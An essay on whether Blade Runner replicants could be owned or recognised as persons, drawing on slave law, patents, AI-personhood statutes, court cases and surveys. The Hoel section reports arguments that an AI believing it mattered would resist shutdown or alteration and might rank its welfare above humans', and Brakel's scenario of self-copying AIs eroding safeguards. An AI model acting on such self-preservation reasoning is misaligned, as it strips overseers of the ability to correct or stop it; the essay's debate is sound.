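Congress banned the import of slaves starting in 1808. According to the Equal Justice Initiative's *Domestic Slave Trade* (2014), new demand then had to be met through births and domestic trade, and owners and traders forcibly moved an estimated one million people from the Upper South to the Lower South between 1810 and 1860. The counts below come from the U.S. Census Bureau's *United States - Race and Hispanic Origin* (2002).

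| Census | Enslaved people | Growth since previous census |
|---|---|---|
| 1810 | 1,191,362 | – |
| 1820 | 1,538,022 | 29% |
| 1830 | 2,009,043 | 31% |
| 1840 | 2,487,355 | 24% |
| 1850 | 3,204,313 | 29% |
| 1860 | 3,953,760 | 23% |

The number of enslaved people in the United States more than tripled in fifty years, growing about 2.4 per cent a year. Births account for most of the increase, though smugglers brought in some people after 1808 and the country gained territory where people already held slaves. The American Social History Project's *Background Information on Slavery in the U.S* estimates that slave traders had brought only about 450,000 people to the United States in all, roughly a ninth of the number enslaved there in 1860. Enslaved populations grew by reproduction almost nowhere else in the hemisphere.

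Owners understood the financial value of this. In January 1819 Thomas Jefferson, the former president, wrote to Joel Yancey about the deaths of five small children on his land in a year (*Extract from Thomas Jefferson to Joel Yancey*, published by Monticello). He feared that the overseers were not giving the mothers enough time to look after their children. He reasoned that a child raised every two years brought more profit than the crop of the best labouring man, and was pleased that his interests and his duties coincided. He repeated the calculation in an 1820 letter to John Wayles Eppes, where he called the children a woman bore "an addition to the capital".

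One planter's letters cannot show how many owners planned births, but owners profited from births whether or not they planned them. The ability to have children made enslaved people more valuable to their owners but did not free them. Where it led an owner like Jefferson to protect infants, it gave those infants no rights.

### Freedom by birth

A legislature could reverse the rule of descent without abolishing slavery, as Pennsylvania did in 1780 and Brazil did in 1871 with its Law of the Free Womb. Under the Brazilian law, children born to enslaved women from then on were free, but their mothers stayed enslaved and the mothers' owners kept charge of the children until they were eight. An owner could then hand a child over to the government in return for a bond or, as most did, keep the child working until the age of twenty-one. When Brazil abolished slavery in 1888, the oldest of these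 children were sixteen, so none had reached the age at which the law would have released them.

These children were free because the law had changed, since their mothers could already have children before it. A free-womb law would also work badly for replicants. It would free Rachael's daughter if she were born after it passed, but not K, who has no mother. Brazil had stopped importing slaves from Africa in the 1850s, so slavery there would eventually have died out with the last people born before the law. But Wallace's factory could keep making new slaves.

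### Patents on living things

Patent law is closer to Wallace's business because it covers designers' inventions. A patent gives an inventor the right, usually for twenty years from the application, to stop others from making, using or selling the invention, but it does not make the inventor the owner of every copy.

Until 1980 it was unclear whether anyone could patent a living organism like a bacterium in the United States. Ananda Chakrabarty, an engineer at General Electric, had altered a bacterium so that it could break down several components of crude oil, and the Patent Office refused him a patent on the bacterium itself. In *Diamond v. Chakrabarty*, the Supreme Court ruled five to four in his favour. The majority thought the relevant distinction was between products of nature and human inventions, and that a living thing could be either. In 1988 Harvard obtained a patent on mammals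 engineered to develop cancer, most famously the OncoMouse. The claim included animals whose ancestors had received the altered gene, so it covered descendants that nobody had engineered individually.

The leading case on later generations is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bowman v. Monsanto Co* (2013). Monsanto had patented a genetic change that lets soybean plants survive the weedkiller glyphosate. A patent holder who sells an article normally cannot control its later use or resale. As WilmerHale's *Supreme Court Holds That Exhaustion Doctrine Does Not Permit Purchasers of Patented* explains, Vernon Bowman bought mixed soybeans from a grain distributor and planted them. He sprayed the crop with glyphosate, which killed the plants without Monsanto's trait, then saved some of the harvest to replant. He did the same for several more seasons.

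Bowman argued that seeds are meant to be planted and that soybeans replicate themselves. The justices unanimously rejected this, pointing out that he had controlled the planting. He could eat or sell his beans, but he needed Monsanto's permission to grow a new crop from them because that made new copies of the invention. The justices deliberately kept the ruling narrow. Patent Docs' *Bowman v. Monsanto Co. (2013)* (2013) quotes Justice Kagan's remark that in another case, self-replication "might occur outside the purchaser's control". She left open how the law would treat such a case.

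Patent law makes an exception for human beings. Since 2011, American law has barred patents on claims "directed to or encompassing a human organism". The Patent Office had announced in 1987 that it would reject claims covering a human being, because the Constitution does not allow property rights in one. A 1998 European Union directive also excludes the human body "at the various stages of its formation and development" from patenting. For other living material, the directive extends a patent to later generations with the same patented characteristics.

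Congress did not define "human organism", and the boundary is uncertain. In 1997 the biologist Stuart Newman, hoping to provoke a debate, applied for a patent on embryos and animals made partly from human cells. The Patent Office rejected the application partly because its claims would have covered human beings. In 2014 the European Union's highest court held that an unfertilised human egg stimulated to divide is not a human embryo if it lacks the inherent capacity to develop into a human being. That test would not settle the status of a replicant's embryo, because someone would first have to decide whether the adult it grew into was human.

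### Who would own Rachael's daughter?

Rachael's daughter is a useful test of these rules because she has a manufactured mother, a father of uncertain origin and no designer. A court would first ask whether Rachael was anyone's property. If Rachael was a free person, her daughter was born free. But the film's society treats replicants as property, so suppose a court did the same.

Under a law like Virginia's, the daughter would belong to Rachael's owner. The Tyrell Corporation made Rachael, and Wallace later acquired what remained of the company, so he could claim her child. Rachael's escape would not change this, since an escaped slave was still a slave in law. Whether Deckard is human would not matter either, although it could decide the case under the older English rule that a child takes the father's status. Wallace could also claim any children the daughter had, her daughters' children,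 and so on indefinitely.

The Roman argument about fruits would matter if Wallace leased out his workers instead of selling them. Under the rule for livestock, a farm that leased a replicant would keep her children, but under the rule for slaves they would go to Wallace. He would therefore do better to argue that replicants are human beings, as Brutus argued of slaves, while still denying that they are free.

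A patent would give Wallace a much weaker claim to Rachael's daughter. He would have to show that a replicant is not a "human organism", which is hard when one has had a child by a man who may be human. Rachael existed in 2019, so a patent on her design would have expired by about 2039, ten years before the second film is set. The child might also have inherited too few of the patented features to count as a copy.

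It is also unclear who would have infringed the patent. Bowman chose to plant his seeds, but Rachael conceived after she escaped, when no buyer or owner controlled what she did. Wallace could say that Rachael made the copy herself, but he would then be treating her as both a person who can break the law and the product she unlawfully copied. Even if he won, a court would normally award him money or order the copying to stop, but it would not award him the child.

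Patents would be more useful for Wallace's plan to breed workers. A farm that bought a fertile replicant might own her children, but it would probably need a licence to breed her, as Bowman needed one to grow his crop. Wallace could then collect a fee for every birth until the patent expired.

### The prohibition of slavery

All of this assumes that someone may own Rachael. *Slavery Convention*, Allain's note for the United Nations, traces the international definition of slavery to a 1926 treaty, which describes it as "the status or condition of a person" over whom someone exercises "any or all of the powers attaching to the right of ownership". A 1956 treaty and the 1998 statute of the International Criminal Court contain the same definition in substance. The police use K's labour and decide whether he lives, so his situation fits the definition if he is a person.

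The Thirteenth Amendment to the United States Constitution, ratified in 1865, bans slavery and involuntary servitude except as punishment for a crime. It does not specify who can be a slave. In 2011 the animal-rights group PETA asked a federal court in California to declare that SeaWorld was holding five orcas in slavery. The judge dismissed the case the following year, ruling that the amendment applies only to persons, which orcas are not. K's lawyer would face the same obstacle and would have to establish K's personhood by other means, such as a statute or an earlier ruling.

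In the 1926 definition, "person" cannot mean only someone whom local law calls a person. If it did, a government could comply with the treaty by declaring its slaves things, which is roughly how slave codes already classed them. So Wallace could not defend himself just by citing a statute that lists replicants as products. But the treaty's drafters had human beings in mind, and the treaty contains no test for whether anyone else qualifies as a person.

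### Where the comparison fails

Enslaved people were human beings, and their owners had every reason to know it. Owners talked with them, had them baptised and had children with them, and courts tried them for crimes. In Virginia, an overseer's wife told Thomas Keye's son that Elizabeth was his sister and he must call her that. Slaveholders denied these facts and profited from doing so; they were not making an honest mistake about an unfamiliar kind of being.

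The history of slavery cannot show that replicants are persons, because comparing them to enslaved people assumes that they are. Used carelessly, the comparison can also suggest that the humanity of enslaved people was once an open question. The history is more useful as evidence of how legislators behave when recognising someone's freedom would deprive owners of their property. Any real doubt about whether a created being could feel or think would have to be settled by studying the being.

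The rebels could also object that a replicant birth might change minds in a way that births in Virginia did not. Everyone in Virginia knew that enslaved women could have children, whereas people in 2049 believe that replicants are sterile. They may be right, but people can be astonished by a birth and still see no reason to give up their property. Keye's victory unsettled Virginia's planters, and within seven years their assembly had passed a law to prevent others like it. The historian Kathleen Brown, whom Morgan quotes, observes that the people who had most seriously challenged slave property became the means of increasing it.

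## Legal personhood for created beings

The ban on slavery would protect K only if a court or legislature accepted that he is a person. A being can become a legal person in several ways, few of which depend on what it can think or feel.

### How something becomes a legal person

Most legal systems divide the world into subjects, which have rights and duties, and objects, which have neither. A human baby becomes a subject by being born alive. The state then usually issues a birth certificate, which *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) regards as recognition of a person who already exists. A government that refuses to issue one can make it very hard for someone to use her rights, but it cannot turn her into an object. A company, by contrast, doesn't exist until an official registers it, so registration creates the legal person.

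Legislators can also make a person by special statute. New Zealand's parliament did this for the Whanganui River in 2017 and provided two guardians to speak for it. Jacobin's *Giving Rights to Robots Is a Bad Idea* (2026) lists more recent attempts, including a bill to make whales legal persons in New Zealand, a declaration by indigenous tribes in favour of the Colorado River, and a measure in Puerto Rico giving legal personality to zygotes (fertilised eggs). The people behind these measures would probably disagree about what a person is, but each group wanted to protect something, and personhood was an available means. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) generalises from cases like these, treating personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society confers to solve practical problems, not as a fact to be discovered.

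K has no birth certificate, no entry in a register and no statute of his own. Without these, he would struggle even to argue his case, because an object cannot sue, so somebody else would have to go to court for him.

Registering K as a company would not help him much. Wallace could form a separate company for each replicant and hold all the shares. K would then be the property of a company that is itself a legal person, and Wallace could dissolve that company whenever he liked. Alexander and Simon quote Schwitzgebel's remark that corporate personhood "barely touches the problem of slavery and murder". The existence of companies does refute the claim that only humans can be legal persons. But lawmakers gave companies rights for the convenience of the humans who trade with them, which is no reason to think that K matters for his own sake.

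Some American lawyers may still argue for legal personhood by analogy with companies. Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, thinks one could build a plausible case for AI personhood on the existing rights of business corporations. Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024), in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, agree that companies are the closest comparison but count this against robot rights, because they think corporate rights have mainly strengthened capital against workers, consumers and voters. They also argue that machines are not the kind of thing that anyone can grant or deny rights to. This argument relies on theories that tie the mind to a living body, so it would not obviously exclude replicants, which have living bodies.

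### Birth and species clauses

In 2002 the United States Congress passed a law to make clear that infants who survive an abortion are persons. Under this law, now section 8 of Title 1 of the United States Code, the words "person", "human being", "child" and "individual" in federal statutes and regulations include "every infant member of the species homo sapiens who is born alive". An infant is born alive if it leaves its mother's body completely and then breathes, has a heartbeat or moves its muscles. The definition expressly covers delivery by caesarean section.

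Rachael's daughter was delivered by caesarean and lived, so she meets the condition about birth. It is harder to say whether she belongs to the species, and section 8 contains no test for it. Nobody needs a test for ordinary infants because having a human mother is proof enough, but Rachael's daughter lacks that proof. If Deckard is human, her lawyer could argue that she has a human father and that she looked and developed like any other baby, and a sympathetic judge might well accept that.

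K cannot claim personhood under section 8, since he was never an infant and was never born. But the word "include" sets a minimum, and section 1 of the same title extends "person" to companies, which are neither born nor members of a species. Section 8 therefore does not exclude K. A judge would have to rely on the ordinary meaning of "person" and on what Congress intended, though Congress certainly did not have replicants in mind.

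A baby from an artificial womb would not meet the definition of "born alive" either, since she would not have come out of her mother, but it is hard to imagine a judge calling her an object for that reason. This suggests that birth matters less in such laws than K thinks, and only fixes the moment when a human being becomes a person. Other legislatures, such as Puerto Rico's, have chosen a different moment. If that is birth's only role, the fact that K was not born should matter much less than his species.

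Article 1 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) begins, "All human beings are born free and equal in dignity and rights." This sentence describes human beings and does not define them, so Wallace's lawyers would be misreading it if they argued that replicants are not free because they are not born. The article also calls human beings "endowed with reason and conscience", which fits K better than it fits a newborn. Article 2 forbids distinctions based on "birth or other status". The drafters had family and social origin in mind, but K's lawyer could fairly ask why being manufactured is different. However, the Declaration is not binding, and the lawyer would still have to show that K is a human being under Article 1.

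Until 2011, Spain's civil code counted a fetus as born for civil purposes only if it had a "human figure" and lived for twenty-four hours outside the womb. Rachael's daughter would have qualified, but K would not have, despite his human figure, because he was never a fetus in a womb.

Clauses like these could produce a child who is a person and a mother who is property. Under slave law, by contrast, the child took the mother's status. A court that called the daughter a person would find it awkward to defend Rachael's status as property, because the daughter would qualify as someone extracted from "his or her mother", and the court would be calling that mother a thing. *The Line* (Boyle, 2024) discusses the line that people imagine between our species and the rest of the world, which they also expect to separate persons from objects. The two boundaries coincide for almost everyone alive but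 might not for Rachael and her daughter, and the statutes give a judge little help in deciding which one to follow.

### Solum's trustee and the electronic person

In his 1992 article *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, the law professor Lawrence Solum asked whether an artificial intelligence could become a legal person. The first of his two imaginary cases is an AI serving as a trustee, managing money for someone else's benefit. One objection is that the AI could not pay for its mistakes, and Solum answers that it could carry insurance. Another is that it might not cope with a situation nobody had foreseen. Both objections concern whether the AI would be useful and safe in the job, so answering them would not show whether it had interests of its own.

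In Solum's second case, an AI claims constitutional rights for its own sake, such as free speech or freedom from involuntary servitude. Opponents might say that it isn't human, that it lacks something essential such as consciousness or a soul, or that it ought to be property because people made it. Solum did not think any of these objections was decisive against every possible AI. He thought people would have very good reason to treat an AI as a person if it behaved in the right way and scientists found that the processes behind its behaviour were fairly similar to those in a human mind. K would easily meet this standard, but no court has adopted it.

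The European Parliament considered a version of the trustee case. In a resolution of February 2017, which opens by mentioning Frankenstein's monster and Čapek's robots, it asked the European Commission to consider a new long-term status for robots, under which the most sophisticated would become "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused. According to *Tool or Colleague?*, hundreds of experts in AI and robotics signed an open letter against the idea. They argued that a robot with a natural person's status would acquire human rights, and that a company's status assumes there are humans behind it.

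The Commission never proposed such a law. In October 2020 the Parliament itself recommended that new liability rules begin by clarifying that AI systems have "neither legal personality nor human conscience". The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places duties on the companies that supply and use AI systems.

Electronic personhood would not have helped K, because the European Parliament's 2017 resolution defined smart robots as lacking life in the biological sense, which excludes replicants. The status was also a way of compensating victims, and an electronic person could have owed damages for an injury while still being someone's property.

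### The elephant at the Bronx Zoo

Courts have dealt more directly with captivity in cases about animals. Happy was an Asian elephant who had lived at the Bronx Zoo since 1977. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an American campaign group, asked the New York courts to release her to a sanctuary by a writ of habeas corpus, an old procedure for challenging unlawful detention. Anyone can seek the writ on a prisoner's behalf, which solves the problem that an object cannot sue. In June 2022 New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, ruled against Happy by five votes to two.

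Chief Judge Janet DiFiore, writing for the majority, accepted that elephants are intelligent and deserve good care, but held that habeas corpus protects the liberty of human beings and that Happy was not a person. She gave three main reasons. First, legal rights go with the ability to accept duties, which humans have as a species and elephants do not. Second, freeing Happy would have an "enormous destabilizing impact" on society, because owners of pets, farm animals and service animals could face similar claims. Third, if such a change was wise, the legislature should make it.

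Judge Rowan Wilson replied that courts had used the writ for enslaved people, and for women and children, when the law gave them few rights or none. He thought the judges should have asked whether keeping an elephant in those conditions was so cruel and so contrary to its nature that a court ought to release it, and that they could answer this without first deciding whether Happy was a person. Judge Jenny Rivera, the other dissenter, stressed Happy's autonomy and thought her captivity unjust in itself. The argument about duties also has a difficulty, because infants can obtain the writ even though they cannot accept duties.

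The majority dealt with the case of infants by comparing species instead of individuals, much as philosophers do who think a human infant's status depends on its kind. That comparison would help K, because he and the other replicants perform duties for a living, so their kind can clearly accept them. The statement that the writ protects human beings would count against him unless he is one. Wallace's lawyers would rely most on the destabilising effect of freeing replicants, since an economy that runs on their labour has far more to lose than zoo owners do. Morally, this is the majority's weakest reason, because the more people a society has wrongly enslaved, the more disruption it will suffer by freeing them.

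In 2025 Colorado's supreme court rejected a similar petition for five elephants, holding that the state's habeas statute covers no nonhuman animal, however sophisticated its mind. *Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel, 2026) mentions rulings in some other countries that gave chimpanzees and orangutans a form of personhood. No court has had to consider a nonhuman captive that could testify in its own case.

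### American laws against AI personhood

Some state legislatures have ruled out legal personhood for AI before anyone has brought a case. According to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, a California Law Review article, Idaho enacted the first American law against AI personhood in 2022. North Dakota changed its definition of "person" to exclude AI in 2023, and Utah followed in 2024 with a longer list of things that cannot be persons than Idaho's. The legislators behind the Idaho and Utah laws seem to have believed that only *Homo sapiens* should qualify and that extending personhood further would dilute human rights.

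The table separates these laws from three proposals made in 2026, giving the latest stage reported for each.

| State | Stage | What it excludes from personhood | Would it cover a replicant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Enacted 2022 | AI, nonhuman animals, environmental elements, inanimate objects | Only if a replicant is a nonhuman animal |
| North Dakota | Enacted 2023 | AI, animals, environmental elements, inanimate objects | Only if a replicant is an animal and not a human being |
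| Utah | Enacted 2024 | AI, nonhuman animals, plants, land, weather and more, plus other living things that are not human beings | Yes, unless a replicant is a human being |
| Oklahoma | Bill filed January 2026 | AI | Probably not |
| Missouri | Bill before a Senate committee, March 2026 | AI | Probably not |
| Kentucky | Bill announced September 2026 | AI | Probably not |

People normally use "artificial intelligence" for software and machines, so the word "AI" alone would probably not cover K, even though a replicant is both artificial and intelligent. A bill that defined AI as any artificial system capable of reasoning might cover him. He is not an inanimate object. In Idaho his status would depend on whether he is a nonhuman animal, which is again a question of species. Utah's law ends with a clause covering any other member of a taxonomic domain that is not a human being. A domain is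 one of the broadest groups in biology, and the one that includes humans also includes mushrooms, so the clause covers nearly every living thing except humans. It would cover K unless he is human.

Utah's law forbids officials to "recognize" personhood in anything on the list, as well as to grant it, so K's supporters could not avoid the ban by arguing, as Alexander and Simon would, that he was already a person. But a state law cannot settle what the United States Constitution means, so a federal court could still decide that K's ownership breached the Thirteenth Amendment.

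The sponsors of the 2026 bills have mostly been concerned with blame. Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* quotes Representative Cody Maynard, who filed the Oklahoma bill, as saying that AI should have no more rights "than a hammer would". He fears that the maker of a self-driving car could blame a crash on its software. James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, reports that Representative Adrielle Camuel likewise wants to prevent people from using AI to avoid criminal liability. Legislatures can pursue this sensible aim without denying anyone personhood. Employers commonly have to pay for harm that their employees do at work, although the employees are persons. A legislature could free K and also make the police department liable for his conduct.

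Senator Mike Moon's Missouri bill goes further. It would declare AI "nonsentient" and prevent it from owning property, marrying or managing a company, according to KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations*. Today's systems may well be nonsentient, but passing the bill would not make later ones nonsentient. If someone built a sentient system, its lawyer might be unable to offer evidence of its sentience because the question would already be settled by statute. A similar declaration about replicants would serve Wallace's interests.

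### Argentina's non-human corporations

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has proposed the opposite policy. In June 2026 he and his deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, announced in the Financial Times a new kind of company that AI agents or robots could own and run entirely. Human shareholders would be optional. They had sent a draft bill to the Argentine Congress a few days earlier. A column in Daily Maverick by Steven Boykey Sidley, a professor at the University of Johannesburg, describes the exchange that followed.

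The historian Yuval Noah Harari replied that legal personhood would give an AI a master key to the financial, economic and political systems, with no human to hold responsible when something went wrong. The threat of prison, which deters human executives, would not deter a machine. Milei had traced his idea to the Dutch East India Company, founded in 1602. Harari pointed out that the company had governed Batavia, now Jakarta, for its own profit, and warned that people in an "AI-state" could be governed by companies with no humans in them.

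Milei answered that personhood would make AI agents easier to govern because officials could monitor, fine, disable or dissolve them and seize their assets. Sidley, who describes this kind of personhood as a leash, ends up closer to Milei on this point because there is nobody to summon or fine when an agent without legal standing empties a bank account.

Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) summarises a paper by Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank, who points out that AI entities cost almost nothing to create. An owner could divide a risky business among many of them, each with too little money to pay its victims. If they all ran on the same model, one defect could make them fail together. Zucca thinks limited liability could still work if courts added up the debts of entities under common control and made developers pay for defects in their models. This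 would make humans or human companies answerable for the AI entities, which partly answers Harari's objection.

Neither Milei nor Harari discusses whether an AI matters for its own sake. A government that may disable and dissolve a legal person for breaking the rules does not regard that person as having full moral status. Replicants would gain little from the Argentine bill even if it covered them, because it might let them own a company but would not prohibit enslaving them.

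### Hoel and Aguirre's objection to natural personhood

Natural personhood would give a created being much more, including rights that no government could simply cancel. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel thinks that granting it to AI would be disastrous. He writes in *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) that it would rapidly lead to human disempowerment. He cites *The Rights Monster*, a manuscript he is preparing with Anthony Aguirre, a founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. The manuscript is unpublished, but Hoel's 2026 paper gives some of his reasons.

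An AI that believed it mattered for its own sake would have a selfish reason to resist being shut down or altered. It might also conclude that its welfare outweighed ours. Hoel compares this with Robert Nozick's utility monster, an imaginary being that benefits so much more from resources than anyone else that a utilitarian would have to give it everything. Hoel thinks an AI that killed humans on these grounds would be acting correctly by its own standards, following a moral theory that some humans accept.

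This is a better argument against maximising total welfare than against rights. A right to life normally protects its holder from people who would kill her to increase total welfare, so giving AIs that right would not entitle them to kill humans who benefited less from living. The objection is stronger if it concerns numbers and ordinary legal powers. Brakel, who also writes for the Future of Life Institute, imagines millions of near-identical AIs that can own property, publish at almost no cost and sue. He expects that they would challenge even modest safeguards, such as a rule that AI-generated content must carry a label, and would sometimes win. Humans could then lose much of their influence even if no one violated their rights. If AIs could also vote, they could gain more votes by copying themselves.

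Hoel's remedy is to build AI systems that are as unlikely as possible to be conscious. He calls such systems "qualiaphobic", from "qualia", philosophers' term for what experiences feel like. His clearest example is a lookup table, which matches each input to a stored answer and has almost no inner workings that a theory of consciousness could apply to. Designers would try to make their systems more like such cases. Nobody would have a reason to recognise the resulting systems as natural persons, and Hoel hopes that an AI that justifiably believed it was not conscious would not want recognition.

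A company could not make a replicant qualiaphobic without making something quite different from a replicant. Hoel judges unfamiliar systems partly by their resemblance to brains we know to be conscious. He says that an alien brain with biological neurons and a structure much like ours would have a similar potential for consciousness, even though nobody yet knows which theory of consciousness is correct. K's brain is presumably even closer to ours. By Hoel's standard K belongs with humans, and like them he cannot duplicate himself overnight.

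### How courts balance rights

Alexander and Simon address a narrower fear, that if an AI were a natural person, it would be illegal to switch it off when it became dangerous. They reply that having a right does not mean winning every case, because courts routinely weigh rights against each other. They take no side on whether anyone should build an AI that would be a natural person, and they do not think any present system is one.

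Human rights judges first ask whether a restriction on one person serves a legitimate aim, such as protecting someone else. They then ask whether it is proportionate, including whether a milder one would be enough. In *Von Hannover v. Germany* (2004), for example, the European Court of Human Rights put a public figure's privacy ahead of the press's freedom to publish because the public gained little from the news. American courts use a similar balance to decide how much of a hearing someone must have. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), they consider how much the person stands to lose, how likely the procedure is to produce a mistake and whether more safeguards would help, and what the government needs.

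Suppose the police suspect that a replicant, whom the courts have recognised as a person, is about to kill someone. They could detain him at once, as they can a dangerous psychiatric patient or someone with a serious infectious disease, and hold a hearing soon afterwards, at which he would have a lawyer. To keep him confined as a danger to others, American officials would need clear and convincing evidence, the standard the Supreme Court set for psychiatric commitment in *Addington v. Texas* (1979). They could not kill him if confining him would protect the public. K's ordinary work, which is to find runaway replicants and shoot them, meets none of these requirements. A replicant can lose his life on K's judgment alone, and nobody asks whether an arrest would be enough.

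Digital persons would differ from replicants because someone can pause them. Alexander and Simon argue that switching off an AI while preserving its state restricts its liberty but does not end its existence, so courts could allow this far more readily than deletion. The government would have to review each case periodically and justify any extension, since a pause that never ends amounts to deletion. A replicant like K cannot be paused, so he would age in his cell and lose those years, as a human prisoner does. A court might therefore suspend a digital person on evidence too weak to justify locking up a replicant, even if it gave both the same moral status.

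Alexander and Simon suggest that an AI should qualify as a natural person only if it is robustly inclined to act morally, though they leave the final list of criteria open. This condition would treat created beings more harshly than humans, who don't have to pass such a test. A human murderer is still a person with rights in prison, but Roy Batty, who murders several people in the 1982 film, might never qualify as a person. The condition makes sense as a precaution against building dangerous machines, but using it to decide who may have a hearing would exclude the beings most likely to need one.

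Alexander and Simon also leave much of Hoel's worry unanswered. A judge can decide whether one dangerous AI should stay switched off, but it is less clear how she could weigh millions of lawful purchases, publications and lawsuits that each do little harm. So courts might keep the power to stop any particular AI while humans as a group steadily lost influence.

Courts can balance two parties' rights only after accepting that both parties can have rights. The majority in Happy's case did not reach that balancing because they first decided that she was not a person. Wilson wanted to examine her captivity before deciding what she was. A replicant would do much better under Wilson's approach. A judge who began with what the police do to K would have to explain what could justify it, and could not dismiss the case just because K was manufactured.

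## Surveys and experiments on which beings people would protect

Most American voters agree with legislators who refuse to grant AI legal personhood. According to The Center Square's *Poll* (2026), 77% of registered voters think people should always treat AI as a tool under human control, 11% think advanced AI systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood, and 12% are not sure. The polling firm Noble Predictive Insights questioned 2,585 people from 1 to 4 June. Support for eligibility was 11% among both Democrats and Republicans and 12% among independents. It was higher among people aged 18 to 29 (21%) and Black respondents (24%), although 62% of Black respondents chose the tool option.

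The two options were so far apart that neither fitted someone who wants humans to stay in control of AI but also thinks it would be wrong to torture an AI that could feel.

Verasight's *Americans who use AI for mental health divide over legal rights* (2025) reports a September 2025 survey of 353 Americans who had used AI for mental-health or emotional support. Only 8% thought that advanced AIs should eventually have rights similar to those of humans, but 38% chose a middle option of limited rights, such as protections and obligations. A further 34% would give no AI any legal rights, and 20% were unsure. The margin of error is nearly seven points, and these respondents may well feel warmer towards AI than most voters do.

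### Asking about AI that can feel

Other surveys ask people to suppose that an AI is sentient. In the 2023 round of AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS), a recurring survey by the American research group Sentience Institute, 38% of American adults supported legal rights for sentient AI (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024). In *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence*, an article from 2021, researchers asked 1,061 American adults which of nine groups include at least some "persons" whom the law should protect. About a third included sentient AI, the lowest figure for any group, below corporations and people who will live in the far future. The article also cites a survey of more than 500 law professors in which just over 6% thought that any AI counted as a person in law.

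| Survey | Respondents | Position | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Center Square, 2026 | Registered voters | Advanced AI should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood | 11% |
| Verasight, 2025 | Users of AI for emotional support | Advanced AIs should eventually have rights similar to humans | 8% |
| Verasight, 2025 | Users of AI for emotional support | Some very advanced AIs should have limited rights | 38% |
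| Anthis and colleagues, 2023 | American adults | Sentient AI should have legal rights | 38% |
| *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence*, 2021 | American adults | Some sentient AIs are persons the law should protect | About a third |

The surveys differ in too many ways to show that the word "sentient" raises support from 11% in the 2026 poll to 38% in the AIMS survey. The AIMS researchers ask whether people agree with a statement, and people tend to agree with statements, whereas the 2026 pollsters made respondents choose between rights and human control. The AIMS researchers also exclude people with no opinion when they calculate agreement, but this explains little of the gap, because excluding the unsure would raise support in the 2026 poll only from 11% to 12.5%.

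Survey questions about sentient AI are closer to the case of replicants because respondents have to suppose that the AI can feel, as viewers of *Blade Runner 2049* do with K. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the American public. More respondents supported than opposed protecting the welfare of AI systems with subjective experience, but far fewer supported this than supported protecting animals or the environment.

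Many people would rather that nobody made sentient AI. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports the AIMS wave of November and December 2024, which surveyed 1,099 adults chosen to match the American population. Of these, 66% supported a ban on developing sentient AI, compared with 62% in 2023 and 58% in 2021. People might support the ban because such beings would suffer or because they would be dangerous, and the figure doesn't separate the two reasons. Fear probably explains some of the support, since *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023) found that people felt more threatened by AI in 2023 than in 2021. Only nine of its 93 measures changed significantly between those years, despite the arrival of ChatGPT.

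In 2024 Pauketat and colleagues also gave the survey to 1,510 people on Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. The two samples' answers differed significantly on 82% of the questions. Prolific users showed less moral concern for AI, and only 57% of them wanted the ban. They were also more liberal, better educated and more used to AI, but the measured characteristics explained only about 4% of the gap in moral concern. Much research on artificial minds uses Prolific, so the average scores it reports may differ noticeably from the public's. Comparisons between experimental groups are more reliable, because researchers assign participants to the groups at random.

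### Eleven separate rights

In *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (2020), Lima, Kim and colleagues asked 1,270 Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk about 11 rights that future AI programs or robots might have. Respondents rated each right from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The average was negative for ten of the rights, including the rights to be paid and to choose an occupation. People were most opposed to a right to life and a right to hold assets. The only right they favoured on average was protection from cruel treatment and punishment. A smaller sample of 164 people, chosen to represent the country by age, gender and region, ranked the rights in a similar order.

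The study predates ChatGPT, so its exact scores are now mostly of historical interest. But the combination of answers is striking, because an owner who prided himself on treating his slaves kindly could have accepted it. Under those answers, nobody could torture such a being, yet its owner could make it work without pay, choose its job and switch it off.

Even the support for a ban on cruelty doesn't show that people thought robots mattered for their own sake. Lima and colleagues took the idea of a right against cruelty from the robot researcher Kate Darling, who argued, as Kant did about animals, that people who are cruel to robots may become cruel to each other. People may also just dislike doing harm. PRISM's *Lucius Caviola*, an interview with a social scientist, mentions economic games in which people refused to "harm" an AI they explicitly believed was not conscious.

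Lima and colleagues also varied the wording. Support did not differ significantly between "AI programs" and "robots", and describing either as fully autonomous raised it only slightly. The form of the sentence mattered more. Some participants read statements about what humans may do, such as that no one should be able to turn off or kill AI programs, while others read statements that explicitly gave a robot or an AI program a "right". For some of the rights, the first form drew more support. A poll asking whether police may shoot a replicant on sight might therefore get more sympathetic answers than one asking whether replicants have a right to life.

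Participants then spent a minute or two reading one of four sets of cards about legal personhood and answered again. The most effective set gave examples of nonhuman legal persons, such as companies and New Zealand's Whanganui River, and moved opinion by 0.44 of a standard deviation, a moderate effect. Explaining that legal persons need not be human moved it by 0.28, and pointing out that scholars disagree about the requirements moved it by 0.14. On average, people still opposed the same ten rights, but less strongly. Every participant read one of the sets, so no group answered twice without reading any cards. Some of the change may have come from people guessing what the researchers hoped to hear, though that would not easily explain why one set worked so much better than another.

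### Humanlike bodies and good behaviour

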